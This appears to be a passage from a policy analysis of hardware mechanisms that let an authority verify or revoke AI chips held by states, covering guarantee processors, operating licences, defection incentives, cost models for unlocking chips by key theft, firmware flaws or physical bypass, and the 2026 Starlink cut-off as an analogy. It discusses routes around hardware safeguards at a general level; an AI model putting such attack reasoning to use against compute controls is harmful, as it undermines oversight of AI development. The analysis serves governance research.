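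Compulsory updates would close this gap. Petrie and colleagues propose that a guarantee processor could block its chip unless it receives new firmware regularly, for example every three months, and each update could include a new table. But a chip that stops working without regular signed messages from outside has, in effect, an operating licence. The second design can constrain a self-sufficient state only by using this feature of the first, and it then needs a lock that the state cannot break. Petrie and Aarne think national attackers can probably defeat the best current enclosures, though nobody knows what this would cost per chip.

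#### Why the design would be open

A state has good reason to fear that a rival's security chip contains a hidden off-switch. The guarantee processor's design and software would therefore be public, and several countries could inspect its production. Aarne and Petrie suggest picking one in a thousand finished devices at random and examining it in detail. If somebody slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, inspectors would have a 63% chance of picking at least one of them.

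Two countries that don't trust each other's inspectors could each supply a guarantee processor for the same device, which would lock if the processors gave different outputs. This would protect each country from the other's back doors. It might also let either country disable the device by changing its own processor's output.

The 2024 plan was meant to avoid inspections and reports. Chips would enforce the rules themselves, without "phoning home", and no authority would need to know who owned them. By 2025 Petrie and colleagues had concluded that early versions could not work this way. A chip cannot distinguish a search for software flaws to repair from a search for flaws to exploit, and a new enclosure may be imperfect. Inspectors would therefore have to visit, which would require a register of chips and owners. The 2025 proposal also makes automatic enforcement optional, so that countries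 could use the devices only to prove what they had done.

The memo expressed hope for convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with the mechanism built in would displace older ones in leading AI work 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts developing them. If development started in January 2027, that would happen between late 2030 and late 2034. Adding the mechanism to existing hardware would be faster. One candidate is the network card, which connects each server to the rest of the cluster and which a third party could replace.

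### When a member state defects

Suppose several states agree to limit their AI development and equip their chips with guarantee processors, and then one of them decides to leave. Aarne and Petrie distinguish agreements in which the chips only supply evidence from those in which the chips also enforce rules.

If the chips only supply evidence, the defector can stop sending it and start forbidden work the same day, because its chips still run as before. The others notice when the next report doesn't arrive, and they can respond at once because their own chips are also unrestricted. This keeps the defector's lead short, but it could also set off a sudden race in which every side has a large stock of chips ready.

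A more careful defector would stay in the agreement and claim to have lost some chips. It could send 5,000 to a secret data centre and report them destroyed in a fire. Since some chips really do go missing, the other states could not be sure it was lying. Aarne and Petrie propose also requiring operating licences, so that the authority can refuse to license any chip reported lost, which would cause no loss to an honest state.

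If the chips enforce the rules, they remain restricted even after the state holding them leaves the agreement. All the approvers, a small group of major states or blocs, must sign new firmware, so that state cannot loosen the rules by writing its own version. Each version also expires, after which the chips lock or fall back to a basic mode that allows only small clusters or workloads already judged safe.

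To prevent one approver from shutting down everybody's chips by refusing to sign, Aarne and Petrie would let some fraction of the approvers extend the current version. The choice of fraction decides whether the others can cut off a major power:

| Signatures needed to extend the current firmware | If an approver defects | Main danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any one approver | It can keep its own chips running under the old rules | It can secretly avoid a stricter update that it has publicly signed |
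| Two of three approvers | Its chips lock or fall back when the firmware expires, unless another approver helps it | Two approvers can threaten to shut down the third |
| All approvers | Its chips lock or fall back, but it can do the same to everyone else | One approver can hold the whole system hostage |

A smaller state that is not an approver can be cut off under any of these arrangements if the approvers act together. Under the first arrangement, the approvers have little power over one another. Aarne and Petrie suggest a similar rule for operating licences, in which a signature from any one of several major states is enough, so that no single government can disable another's chips. This protects against abuse, but it would also let a major state license itself after defecting. A state that makes its own chips could also escape control by resuming production without guarantee processors,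 though this would take time and the others could see it coming.

The worst case for an agreement with enforced rules is a defector that has secretly found a flaw in the firmware. It can free its own chips from the rules, then refuse to sign any update that would loosen them for everyone else. The others would remain bound until they found a way to bypass the rules on their own chips. Largely for this reason, Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on evidence alone would probably be more stable.

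A simple model of two rival powers estimates when one would gain by defecting from their agreement. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side. Winning an AI race is worth *U*, while losing it, or a catastrophe that ruins both sides, is worth 0. If *p* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and *w* is the first defector's chance of winning if it does not, the expected value of defecting is *U* × (1 − *p*) × *w*. The agreement holds as long as this is less than 1.

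With *U* at 1.5 and *p* at 10%, a state gains by defecting only if its chance of winning is above about 74%. Quick detection makes such a lead unlikely. Aarne and Petrie also say that a state never gains by defecting once *p* exceeds 1/*U*, but their inequality gives a threshold of 1 − 1/*U*, which in this example is 33% rather than 67%.

The result depends heavily on how much a state values winning. If winning is worth twice as much as the agreement, a 56% chance of winning is enough for a state to gain by defecting. If winning is worth more than about 2.2 times as much, a state would gain by defecting even if its rival responded immediately and the two entered the race with equal chances.

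## The case that possession decides, and the case for settling for delay

Against a self-sufficient state, both designs ultimately depend on a lock inside a chip that the state keeps in its own building. Many sceptics therefore expect that a state that holds the chips and has good laboratories, plenty of time and no fear of exposure will go on using the chips whatever the authority decides. Four arguments support this conclusion. Other doubters accept that the lock may eventually fail, and ask only that breaking it take a long time or leave traces.

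### Physical control beats the lock in the end

A locked chip still contains everything it needs to compute, so the state holding it only has to stop the lock from interfering with the rest of the chip. The designers have to finish the lock before the chip leaves the factory, and the state can then look for flaws for as long as the chips are worth running.

An essay on the blog struct (2024) compares the proposals from RAND and CNAS to digital rights management, the technology that film and game companies use to stop customers from copying what they buy. The customer has both the locked film and the machine that unlocks it. The essay advises assuming that somebody will find and exploit any flaw, so the implementation has to be nearly perfect.

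The comparison is only partly right. Once one person has stripped the protection from a film, anyone can copy the result, but nobody can copy an unlocked chip, only the method used to unlock it. If the method is code that exploits a firmware flaw, a state can use it on 100,000 chips almost as easily as on one, and the comparison holds. If the method is to cut into the silicon with an ion beam, engineers have to repeat the work on every chip. Ansari thinks national laboratories can do this but considers it economically implausible for thousands of chips.

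Sceptics therefore have a stronger case if they rely on an easily exploited flaw, or on sabotage before the chips ship. Ansari regards sabotage as the more serious threat from states, since a back door planted during design, manufacture or packaging could weaken a whole production run. The sceptics' argument also depends on timing, because a state gains very little if it gets past the lock after the chips are obsolete.

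### A state that expects revocation will not buy

Suppose two governments want to buy AI chips. One is an ally of the authority and expects to remain one, so it can accept a lock that it never expects to notice. The other plans to invade a neighbour in two years and knows that the authority would cut it off, so it will pay extra for chips without a lock or make do with slower chips of its own. The locks therefore end up mostly in the ally's data centres, where the authority has least use for them.

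Even states with no such plans may object. Ansari expects many importing countries to find remote disabling unacceptable because it would give a few chip-producing states, above all the United States, control over equipment that the importers' economies depend on.

A buyer can more easily refuse chips with locks when the seller also offers chips without them. In January 2026 the United States moved from strict exclusion to what the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls managed access, and began allowing sales to China of NVIDIA's H200, a chip just below the American frontier. A buyer who can get H200s has little reason to accept a chip that needs weekly permission to run.

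But a state's intentions can change after it has bought its chips. A friendly government may fall, or enter a war that nobody was planning when the data centre was built. The argument doesn't apply to such a state, and it is weaker for a state that can't get comparable chips from another supplier.

### Substitutes and trained models soften the loss

A state that loses its imported chips keeps whatever it has already made with them. A trained model is a file that the state can run on other hardware.

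Suppose a state has 100,000 revocable chips and 50,000 domestic ones that are half as fast. When the revocable chips stop, it keeps a fifth of its computing power. A model that took 100 days to train on all the chips would now take 500. But the state could still fine-tune its existing model, which means training it further to adapt it to a new task. Fine-tuning typically needs less than 1% of the original computation, according to research by Pistillo and Villalobos that Ansari cites, so it would take under five days on the remaining chips.

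The remaining chips don't have to be in one place either. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models across continents over ordinary internet connections, and that the machines in one project, INTELLECT-1, exchanged results only once every 38 minutes. Those models had up to 10 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of leading developers, so distributed training helps a state more with modest projects than with keeping up with those developers.

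Over a longer period, the state can build up its own chip industry. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes an all-out Chinese effort to end dependence on foreign chips in response to export controls. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concludes that controls on hardware alone will not prevent China from developing advanced AI further. Ansari summarises a game-theoretic model in which Yoon and colleagues found that very strict controls can backfire by speeding up a rival's innovation. A visible threat of revocation could plausibly have the same effect, perhaps years before anyone revoked a chip.

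All this reduces the loss but doesn't eliminate it. In the example above, the state can keep using and adjusting its old model, but it needs five times as long to train the next one, while its rivals continue at full speed.

### The power to disable is itself dangerous

An authority that can shut down a hostile army's chips can also shut down the chips a friendly country's hospitals use. Lennart Heim, who studies computing power and AI policy, warned with Markus Anderljung and Haydn Belfield that intrusive control of computing risks infringing civil liberties and that centralised control could entrench existing inequalities of power. Ansari cites their work and adds that established AI companies might capture the regulator and use it against competitors, and that authoritarian governments could abuse the controls.

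Outsiders could also abuse the power to revoke by disrupting the offices that issue licences. A state that expects a sudden shutdown in a crisis may act before it happens.

Aarne and Petrie suggest dividing the power to revoke among several governments. This would make abuse harder, but it could also let governments friendly to a defector protect it. Ansari notes that nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail.

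People who make this argument can accept that revocation would work perfectly. Their complaint is about the price.

### Which arguments survive without the others

Each of the four claims could turn out to be false, with different effects on the other three:

| Claim that turns out to be false | Effect on the other three |
| --- | --- |
| A state can unlock its chips | Hostile states have more reason to refuse them, and abuse of the power does more harm. Substitutes help as before. |
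| A hostile state will not buy revocable chips | The state may still unlock them. If it bought many, its substitutes are probably poor. Abuse of the power can reach more chips. |
| Substitutes soften the loss | The state may have to buy revocable chips for lack of anything better. It will spend more on unlocking them, and a shutdown is more likely to provoke it. |
| The power to disable is dangerous | Unlocking and substitutes help the state as before. Honest buyers lose a reason to refuse, but a state planning aggression keeps its own. |

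A sceptic can't easily predict that the same state will both break the lock and refuse the chips, because a government that is sure it can break the lock should buy as many chips as it can get. Together, though, the two predictions are a problem for the authority, since a hostile state will buy the chips if it thinks the lock is weak and decline them if it thinks the lock is strong. Revocation then works only on a state that overrates its own engineers, has no other supplier, or became hostile after it bought the chips. Such states surely exist, but the authority can't choose which ones they will be.

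The argument from substitutes depends least on the other arguments. It holds even if the lock is perfect and the state has filled its data centres with revocable chips, although it then supports only the conclusion that the state loses less than the authority hoped.

### Tamper evidence as the standard

Ansari proposes a lower standard than an unbreakable lock. For companies and well-funded private groups, the lock only has to make cheating more expensive than obeying. A company that would save $5 million by evading a licence will not spend $20 million to do it. For states with specialised semiconductor laboratories, Ansari gives up on keeping them out and asks that an attack leave evidence someone can find later. Ansari credits this idea to CNAS.

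The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The agency keeps accounts of declared material, visits sites, runs surveillance equipment, takes environmental samples and studies satellite images. It cannot switch off a reactor, but it can warn other governments, ideally early enough for them to respond before the material becomes a bomb.

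A registry would record each chip's identity number and location. Inspectors would visit a data centre, compare its chips with the registry, and take away a random sample to cut open and examine. Missing chips would suggest diversion, and altered circuits would show tampering. If a state had altered 1% of its chips, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip.

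This works only while the state lets inspectors in and cares what they find. Ansari acknowledges that the IAEA depends on the consent of its members and has no enforcement power of its own. AI chips are also harder to trace than nuclear material, because they give off no radiation for border detectors to pick up.

North Korea shows what can happen when a state stops consenting to inspections. It expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The expulsion gave the world nearly four years' warning, but that did not prevent the test.

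*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a technical report on the sealed-enclosure design, distinguishes two reasons a country might want secure chips. One is to verify what a chip has done, for which evidence of tampering is enough. The other is to guarantee what it will do in future, which requires a chip that disables itself when somebody tampers with it. Revoking an openly defiant state's chips is meant to control their future use, so Ansari's standard cannot replace a working lock in that case.

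Tamper evidence could still help before a state breaks with the authority. A state that means to defy the authority has good reason to practise tampering with its chips while it is still receiving licences. If inspectors found the damaged chips, the authority could shorten the state's licences or stop selling to it before its engineers had mastered the tampering.

### What a delay would be worth

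A lock that fails after two years may still be useful if those are the years that matter. Suppose revocation disables 100,000 chips held by a state, its engineers need a year to find a physical method of unlocking them, and they can then unlock 1,000 chips a week. The state would need almost two years to get half its chips working again. By then, the world's stock of computing power would be about five times as large as on the day of the revocation if it kept doubling every ten months, as Emberson and Owen estimated for NVIDIA chips.

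If the engineers found a firmware flaw instead, all 100,000 chips could return to use at the end of the first year. The state could also do most of the research in advance, starting with a few chips when the first shipment arrives while the rest run normally. The year of searching would then cause no downtime, and the state would lose only the time needed to treat each chip. Delay is therefore most reliable when the lock is slow to remove even for someone who knows how. Petrie hopes to achieve this by scattering thousands of security blocks across each chip.

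### Adding to export controls, or replacing them

RAND's 2024 report on these mechanisms, by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, calls them a "complement to, but not a substitute for all, export controls", as quoted by the EA Crux Project, a website that assesses AI safety measures. Ansari reports that RAND also wanted more research into whether the mechanisms stay secure in an adversary's possession.

Suppose export controls hold a state to 20,000 smuggled chips. If those chips have a lock that the state can defeat on half of them, it ends up with 10,000 working chips. But if the authority trusts the lock enough to drop the controls, and the state buys 100,000 chips with the same lock, it ends up with 50,000. The lock would have to hold on 80% of those chips just to limit the state to 20,000 working chips, as the controls did without it.

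O'Gara and colleagues, who include Kulp, think governments might need extremely high confidence in the hardware before they relax controls on adversaries, and would probably still want several layers of defence. They see a more realistic gain in third countries. If the United States could locate smuggled chips and deactivate them, it would have less reason to extend its controls to every country that smugglers pass through.

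An operating licence could fill a gap in American chip export policy as it has stood since January 2026. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, sellers of H200 chips to China must document who ends up using them, restrict resale and prevent unauthorised remote access. These conditions apply after delivery, and a licence would let the authority respond to a breach by stopping the chips involved.

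Congress has been considering the Chip Security Act, which would require security mechanisms on exported chips. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* lists location checks and software authentication among the possibilities. Neither would by itself stop a chip from running. The paper also raises the question of whether technical controls can substitute for institutional enforcement without making buyers trust American technology less.

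### Questions that evidence could answer

Advocates of licences, advocates of refusal by counterparties and both groups of doubters would give different answers to these questions:

- How long does a national laboratory need to get the first chip of a given design running without a licence, and how much time and money does each further chip take? A high cost per chip would favour the advocates of licences even if the first one fell quickly.
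- When suppliers abroad cut off other kinds of equipment or services, how much did the users get working again, and how soon?
- How much AI work could a state still do a month after revocation, and two years after, using domestic chips, old chips and the models it already has?
- Have governments turned down useful equipment because a rival could disable it, and did they have anything comparable to buy instead?
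- Does international law treat the remote disabling of another state's equipment as unlawful coercion or a use of force, and how have states responded to similar acts?
- When states expected to lose an important capability, did they give way, wait, or act before the loss?

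## Can a state unlock the chips it holds?

A state that breaks an AI chip's security can gain one of four things. Three of these let it run a locked chip. The fourth, a copied device key, only lets it lie about which chip it has.

| What the state obtains | What it can then do | Chips affected | Design defeated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A copy of a device key | Pass off another machine as that chip | One identity per key, until the manufacturer revokes it | Refusal by counterparties |
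| The authority's signing key | Write its own operating licences | Every chip that trusts the key | Operating licences |
| A physical bypass of the lock | Run a chip without licences | One at a time | Operating licences, and rules that chips enforce on one another |
| A flaw in the lock's logic | Run chips without licences | Possibly every chip of that model | The same as for a physical bypass |

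### What a copied device key is worth

A lock that checks licences against the authority's public key accepts only licences that the authority has signed, and a device key cannot produce that signature. A state whose licences have run out could not get its chips working again even by copying every device key in its data centres. A lock that stores a secret of its own, like Petrie's backup blocks, is an exception, because anyone with a copy of that secret can write licences.

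Copied keys could still help a state before it breaks with the authority. Petrie's firmware scheme relies on attestation to limit hoarding of licences, so a state with the device keys could sign false reports and collect more than the authority meant to allow.

A copied key is much more useful for deceiving counterparties. The state can use it to give a revoked chip the identity of one in good standing, and a foreign company may then send that chip a confidential model. But if the authority revokes the certificates of all the state's chips, it also cancels any keys copied from them. The state would then need keys from chips registered to someone else, and the manufacturer might well notice if 500 machines used the same key.

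Nobody has established publicly how hard these keys are to extract. Scher and Thiergart say it is unclear whether current chips could withstand a physical attempt. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, think a holder might succeed, and propose recognising each chip by its distinctive physical traits instead. Their prototype re-identified up to 100% of chips in small tests. A fingerprint should be harder than a key to move to another machine, but someone has to measure it, so fingerprinting adds nothing against a state that deals with no counterparties.

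A state also gains more from faking an attestation of a chip's identity as customers trust attested hardware with larger jobs. The confidential-computing versions that Ansari surveyed did not support work spread over several GPUs, but NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, encrypts the traffic among all 72 GPUs in a rack, according to VentureBeat.

### Stealing the signing key

A state that copies the authority's signing key can sign its own licences without tampering with any chips. Stealing the key is no harder if the state holds a million chips than if it holds 1,000. The state could also keep the theft secret until the authority stopped licensing its chips.

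Splitting the key among several custodians, as Petrie suggests, makes theft less likely. Suppose each of five custodians has a 5% chance of losing a share to a thief during the chips' lifetime, and any three shares are enough to sign. If the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief gets three shares is about 0.1%. But custodians who buy the same security equipment have the same flaws in their security, so the real chance is probably higher.

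The key would also be in constant use. In one of Petrie's examples, a million chips each have 1,000 security blocks that renew their licences twice a day. That comes to 2 billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. No official can review requests at that rate, so computers would have to approve them. A state that couldn't copy the key might still break into those computers and use them to sign its own requests. Longer licences would reduce the volume but make the cut-off slower.

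### What unlocking would cost

A physical bypass and a logic flaw differ mainly in the cost of unlocking each additional chip. Let *F* be the one-off cost of finding a working method, *c* the cost of applying it to each chip, and *N* the number of chips. The average cost of unlocking a chip is then *F*/*N* + *c*.

Published figures for *F* are very rough. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025), a proposal for a chip with an AI model built into its circuits, estimates that reverse-engineering such a chip would take three to six months and require equipment costing $500,000 to $2 million. That estimate assumes a 28-nanometre manufacturing process, much coarser than those used for current AI chips, and covers only working out what the circuits are. At the high end, Petrie's design is meant to stop a secret project with a budget of $1 billion. Petrie chose that sum to describe an attacker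 and did not estimate what an attack would cost.

| One-off cost *F* | *F*/*N* for 10,000 chips | *F*/*N* for 100,000 chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $2 million | $200 | $20 |
| $100 million | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| $1 billion | $100,000 | $10,000 |

Black-market prices in China suggest what a state might pay for chips without a lock. TechSpot's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*, drawing on the Financial Times, compares that price for a DGX B300 server in China with about $400,000 in the United States. The Next Web (2026), citing Reuters, gives April prices of about $1 million in China and $550,000 in the United States. Semafor also reported prices near $1 million and attributed the rise to a crackdown on smuggling. Each server holds eight GPUs, so the price per GPU is $125,000 to $137,500 in China, or $56,000 to $88,000 more than in the United States. These figures somewhat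 overstate the price of the chip alone because they include the rest of the server.

A state that already holds locked chips would compare the cost of unlocking them with the cost of replacing them. If the fixed cost of unlocking, *F*, is $1 billion and the state holds 10,000 chips, unlocking is cheaper when the added cost per chip, *c*, is below about $25,000 to $37,500. With 100,000 chips, that threshold rises to at least $115,000. The black market probably couldn't supply 100,000 of these chips near present prices, so a state with that many locked chips would have reason to pay even more to unlock them.

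A state that has not yet bought chips could pay the American price for locked ones and then unlock them, or pay the black-market premium for chips without a lock. At 10,000 chips, a $1 billion research programme costs more per chip than the premium, so smuggled chips are cheaper. At 100,000 chips, locked ones are cheaper if *c* is below roughly $46,000 to $78,000.

The chips also lose value while the engineers work. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* reports prices of up to $82,000 for servers with NVIDIA's five-year-old A100 chips, or about $10,000 a chip if a server holds eight. Even spread over 100,000 chips, a $1 billion unlocking programme would cost about that much per chip. But the price of these servers had roughly tripled in a few months, so a shortage can make even old chips worth unlocking. A government at war might not care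 about market prices.

#### The cost of each further chip

If engineers find a logic flaw that software can exploit, *c* is close to zero. Even a $1 billion search for the flaw would then cost only $10,000 per chip across 100,000 chips.

A physical bypass of Petrie's distributed locks would have a much higher *c*. With 10,000 blocks on a chip, the state has to disable more than 5,000 of them without damaging the logic beside them. If each alteration succeeds 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, only about 0.7% of chips survive 5,000 alterations, and the state ruins around 150 chips for each one it frees. If the success rate is 99.99%, about 61% of chips survive. The design's strength therefore depends heavily on the error rate, which nobody has measured.

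Time could limit a state more than money would. Even at one minute per alteration, making 5,000 alterations to one chip would occupy a machine for about three and a half days. To alter 100,000 chips, a state would need 1,000 such machines running day and night for most of a year.

Designers can raise both parts of the cost. O'Gara and colleagues assume that AI chips last about three years, or that owners upgrade every two years, and that designers fix each generation's flaws in the next. The state would then have to pay *F* again for each generation. O'Gara and colleagues also suggest making chip designs more varied. If a state's 100,000 chips came in four designs and each design needed its own $1 billion programme, the one-off cost would rise from $10,000 to $40,000 a chip.

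### What the defences have shown so far

No chipmaker has announced an AI chip that needs operating licences, and nobody has published an outside attack on one. The evidence comes from existing chips, other kinds of secure hardware and designs on paper.

Most of the evidence suggests that a state could unlock existing chips. Scher and Thiergart judge firmware licences on current chips "very unlikely to be secure against state actors", though they think security cameras and other ways of detecting tampering might help where inspectors have access. Ansari cites RAND's finding that the H100's security features, which NVIDIA built to keep cloud customers' work separate, don't protect the GPU's own operation from physical attack.

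*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) expects that, without a major effort, mechanisms on AI chips will have flaws that nobody can repair. One reason is that the same chip has to run the AI work and enforce the rules, so a company that wants more secure enforcement may have to delay or redesign its main product. NVIDIA's GPUs also lack a dedicated security module and manage security with a processor that has other functions. If the only remedy is new hardware, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

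In 2025 researchers published physical attacks on confidential-computing hardware from Intel and AMD. The makers say these products were never meant to withstand physical access. *TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be* also stresses this limit, and argues that stronger protection has existed for a long time but few customers would give up performance to get it. Intel, for example, removed one memory safeguard because it slowed the machine down. This is a reason to expect stronger protection if governments demand it, but it does not show whether that protection would stop a state.

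Designs meant to stop states tend to rely on controlling the site. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes purpose-built facilities for protecting AI models from advanced states, and says they can be built today with proven technology. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* requires access controls, guards and inspections so that security doesn't depend on hardware keys and seals alone. A revocable chip has to work without these protections because the attacker controls the site.

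#### Many small locks

Petrie argues for distributed locks partly because the circuits of advanced chips are smaller than most common chip-editing tools can resolve. A commenter in *Some hard problems with anti tampering and their relevance for GPU off-switches*, an online debate, independently proposes similar locks and suggests that bypassing them could be made about as hard as manufacturing the GPU. That seems optimistic for a single chip, since a state doesn't have to reproduce the whole chip, but it may be a fair guess for thousands. O'Gara and colleagues warn that tools for examining and altering chips are becoming cheaper.

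Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for a block that must also resist measurement and deliberate disruption, because makers of smartcards and payment terminals have needed extra circuitry for this. The added size alone is unlikely to make the design impractical. If the protections tripled the size of each block, 10,000 blocks would take up 1.5% of an H100's transistors instead of 0.5%. A larger problem is that all blocks of one type share a design, so an attacker who understands a flaw in one could defeat all 10,000 with very little extra effort. Petrie would therefore mix several types on each chip.

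#### Sealed enclosures

Sealed enclosures that erase their keys when opened are already sold, mostly for equipment that handles other people's cryptographic keys. O'Gara and colleagues note that researchers have not extensively tested such protections on high-performance AI chips. Much of the research concerns smartcards and other low-power devices, but an AI chip gives off hundreds of watts of heat that must escape through the enclosure.

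The author who opened the online debate suspects that building the self-destruct mechanism would be easier than making the enclosure distinguish an attack from a broken air conditioner, or letting technicians repair a device that is meant to stay sealed. If each enclosure wrongly destroyed its chip once in a hundred years on average, a cluster of 100,000 chips would lose about 1,000 a year. Making the sensors less sensitive would reduce these losses but give an attacker more room to experiment. The author concludes that such protections would not significantly hinder a state with easy access to the hardware.

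A state might also tamper with the chip before it is finished. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, examined threats from design to manufacture and found no single countermeasure sufficient. A back door in the lock would act like a logic flaw that the state already knew about, so both *F* and *c* could be low. This route is open mainly to states with people or companies in the supply chain.

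A state could probably unlock today's chips, perhaps cheaply, if licensing firmware were their only protection. It could probably also get the first few chips with distributed locks running eventually. No one knows whether it could unlock tens of thousands of these chips before they became obsolete, and the published arguments on this point are mostly informed guesses.

### Whether AI helps the attacker or the defender

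AI that finds flaws quickly should lower *F* for anyone attacking a lock's logic. Software had begun to do some of this work without AI. Ansari describes automated tools that rediscovered flaws experts had already found by hand in small secure processors. O'Gara and colleagues write that machine learning has helped attackers get past established defences against extracting a chip's secrets through external measurements.

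Defenders can use the same tools before the chip goes into production. Gianfagna (2026) makes this case in *Caspia's AI Makes You a Security Verification Expert*, an article promoting a company that sells this kind of checking, and notes that hardware is hard to patch after manufacture. Designers therefore have only until then to find flaws. The state can keep looking for as long as the chips are useful, so a chip designed in 2027 and still running in 2033 has to withstand the flaw-finding AI available in 2033.

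This favours locks that are simple enough to check completely. In *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) argues that software without exploitable bugs is possible and cites HACMS, a project that the American military research agency DARPA ran from 2013 to 2017. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a small program or circuit does only what its specification allows, and AI could reduce the work such proofs require. Petrie's signature checker is small enough to be a good candidate. A whole GPU's firmware would be harder to verify because it is far larger and changes with every release.

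AI will probably help the defender more with small, newly designed locks, and the attacker more with chips already in data centres. Firmware updates do little to change this for a hostile state, because it can decline them. A proof about a circuit's logic doesn't rule out a physical bypass, because the attacker changes the circuit and the proof no longer applies. AI might help engineers plan a physical bypass, but they would still need machines and time to carry it out on every chip.

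### A test that would settle the question

The project closest to the necessary test concerns verification and has no results yet. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month trial with 16 H100s at a government-funded research institute. Lucid will build the system, and the institute will run an independent team to attack it, using a test plan that Lucid cannot review in advance. Lucid and the institute will publish the results even if the attackers succeed. The company calls adversarial testing one of the least developed parts of the field and says nobody has solved the problem of scaling from two servers to 100,000 chips.

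The same arrangement could test operating licences. A chipmaker would produce several hundred chips with working locks, using the same manufacturing process as for its commercial products. It would give them to a national laboratory in a friendly country, along with the full design, because a hostile state may steal the design. The laboratory would need at least a year and a budget in the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. If chipmakers refused to take part, researchers could start with programmable chips, as O'Gara and colleagues suggest for other protections, but that would test only the lock's logic, not how hard it is to alter the real silicon.

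After unlocking one chip, the laboratory should try to unlock 100 more and record the time, the cost and the number of chips it ruins. Suppose it spends $50 million on the first chip and $5,000 on each further attempt, and 80% of the chips survive. A state with 100,000 chips would then get 80,000 working ones at about $6,900 each, far below the price of a replacement, so the lock would be nearly worthless against a state. If each further attempt cost $200,000 instead, the state would do better to buy smuggled chips while it could find them.

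The laboratory could publish these figures without publishing its methods. A failed attack would be weaker evidence than a successful one, since a hostile state can spend longer and may know of flaws the testers don't. But a cheap, successful attack would show that the design doesn't work before anyone sold the chips to a state that might later defy the authority.

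## Services cut off from abroad: Starlink and American AI models in 2026

Until a laboratory runs a test like that, nobody can observe what a state does once its chips have stopped for good. The closest comparison is a service that a provider cuts off from abroad. People who use a satellite network, or an AI model on a company's servers, don't hold the satellites or servers themselves, so they have no lock to break. Russian troops lost the satellite service Starlink in February 2026, and Anthropic disabled its two most capable models in June on a government order. In October, Ukraine's military drones became subject to a speed limit that was still partly in force at the start of December.

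### How Russian troops lost Starlink

Starlink is a satellite internet service run by the American company SpaceX. To connect, a user needs only a terminal, which is an antenna with a modem. SpaceX has never officially sold Starlink in Russia, but *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?* (Kolomychenko, 2026) describes how Russian troops got it. Reports emerged in 2024 that people were importing terminals through third countries and registering them to front men. Russian soldiers in occupied Ukraine used the terminals to get online at the front and to relay video from drones.

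By the end of 2025, Russian units were mounting Starlink antennas on attack drones that could hit targets up to 80 kilometres behind the lines. According to Meduza (2026), a Russian special unit called Rubikon used video-guided drones to attack moving vehicles on the highway from Pokrovsk to Dnipro, the Ukrainian army's main supply route in western Donbas.

Russia depended on smuggled equipment because its own was much worse. The army's planned network for linking headquarters, scouts and artillery still did not fully work after years of testing and hundreds of billions of roubles of spending. Gonets, a Russian satellite system in development since the 1990s, is so slow that it can carry only short text messages.

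Kolomychenko thinks the attack drones finally prompted Kyiv and SpaceX to act. Both armies were using the same terminals on the same front, and some Ukrainian units had activated theirs unofficially, so SpaceX could not simply switch off an area or every irregular account. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, announced a whitelist instead. Ukrainian users registered their terminals through DELTA, a military platform, or Diia, the government's portal for civilians. SpaceX then disabled every terminal in Ukraine that was not on the list. It also made terminals shut down above 90 kilometres an hour so they would be of little use on an attack drone.

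SpaceX cut the signal on 5 February, according to *Russians cut off from the Starlink system*, an analysis by the Warsaw research institute OSW. Serhiy Beskrestnov, who advises Ukraine's defence ministry on the matter, reported no serious problems for Ukrainian forces, because the vast majority of users had registered in time.

#### What the cut-off did in the first days

For several days Russian units had to rely mainly on traditional means of communication. OSW adds that this limited their activity "according to some sources", but it gives no count of assaults before and after. The claim is plausible but rests on the impressions of people at or near the front.

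Changes in territory are easier to check, and they went in both directions. On 8 and 9 February Ukrainian forces attacked in the east of Zaporizhzhia region and may have advanced five kilometres near Dobropillia. OSW does not attribute this to Russia's loss of Starlink, and DeepState, a Ukrainian group that maps the front, reported that Russia had never captured the towns in question. During the same period Russian forces advanced south-east of Sloviansk, took the town of Shakhove after months of fighting and recovered parts of Kupiansk. The shutdown may have hampered individual units, but it did not stop the Russian army from attacking in several sectors at once.

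The most reliable figures are for long-range drones. According to Ukrainian figures, Russia launched 1,399 drones between the evening of 3 February and the morning of 10 February, including 408 in a single attack on 7 February. These figures are weak evidence about the drones that did use Starlink, because most long-range drones fly to fixed targets and do not need live video.

A second disruption makes later complaints from Russian soldiers harder to interpret. On 10 February Russia's own internet censor began slowing Telegram, the messaging app that many units used to share coordinates and drone footage and to organise air defence. The authorities agreed to postpone the slowdown in the war zone, but by then pro-war bloggers were protesting about both disruptions together.

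#### How long the effect lasted

Some Russians tried to get their terminals back onto the network by looking for Ukrainian citizens willing to register the contraband devices. Operators of Telegram bots claimed they could activate terminals remotely. Ruslan Leviev, who founded the investigative group Conflict Intelligence Team, thought soldiers might also alter a terminal's serial number. All of these tricks aim to make SpaceX accept the terminal as somebody else's. Even if Russian engineers took a terminal apart and learned everything about it, they would still need SpaceX's satellites to use it.

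Replacing the service was more promising. On 9 February, four days after the shutdown, Beskrestnov announced that Russia had begun supplying the front with large numbers of terminals that use its own Yamal and Express satellites. Russia also made more use of mesh networks to guide drones. In a mesh, each radio relays its neighbours' signals, so the drone needs no satellite.

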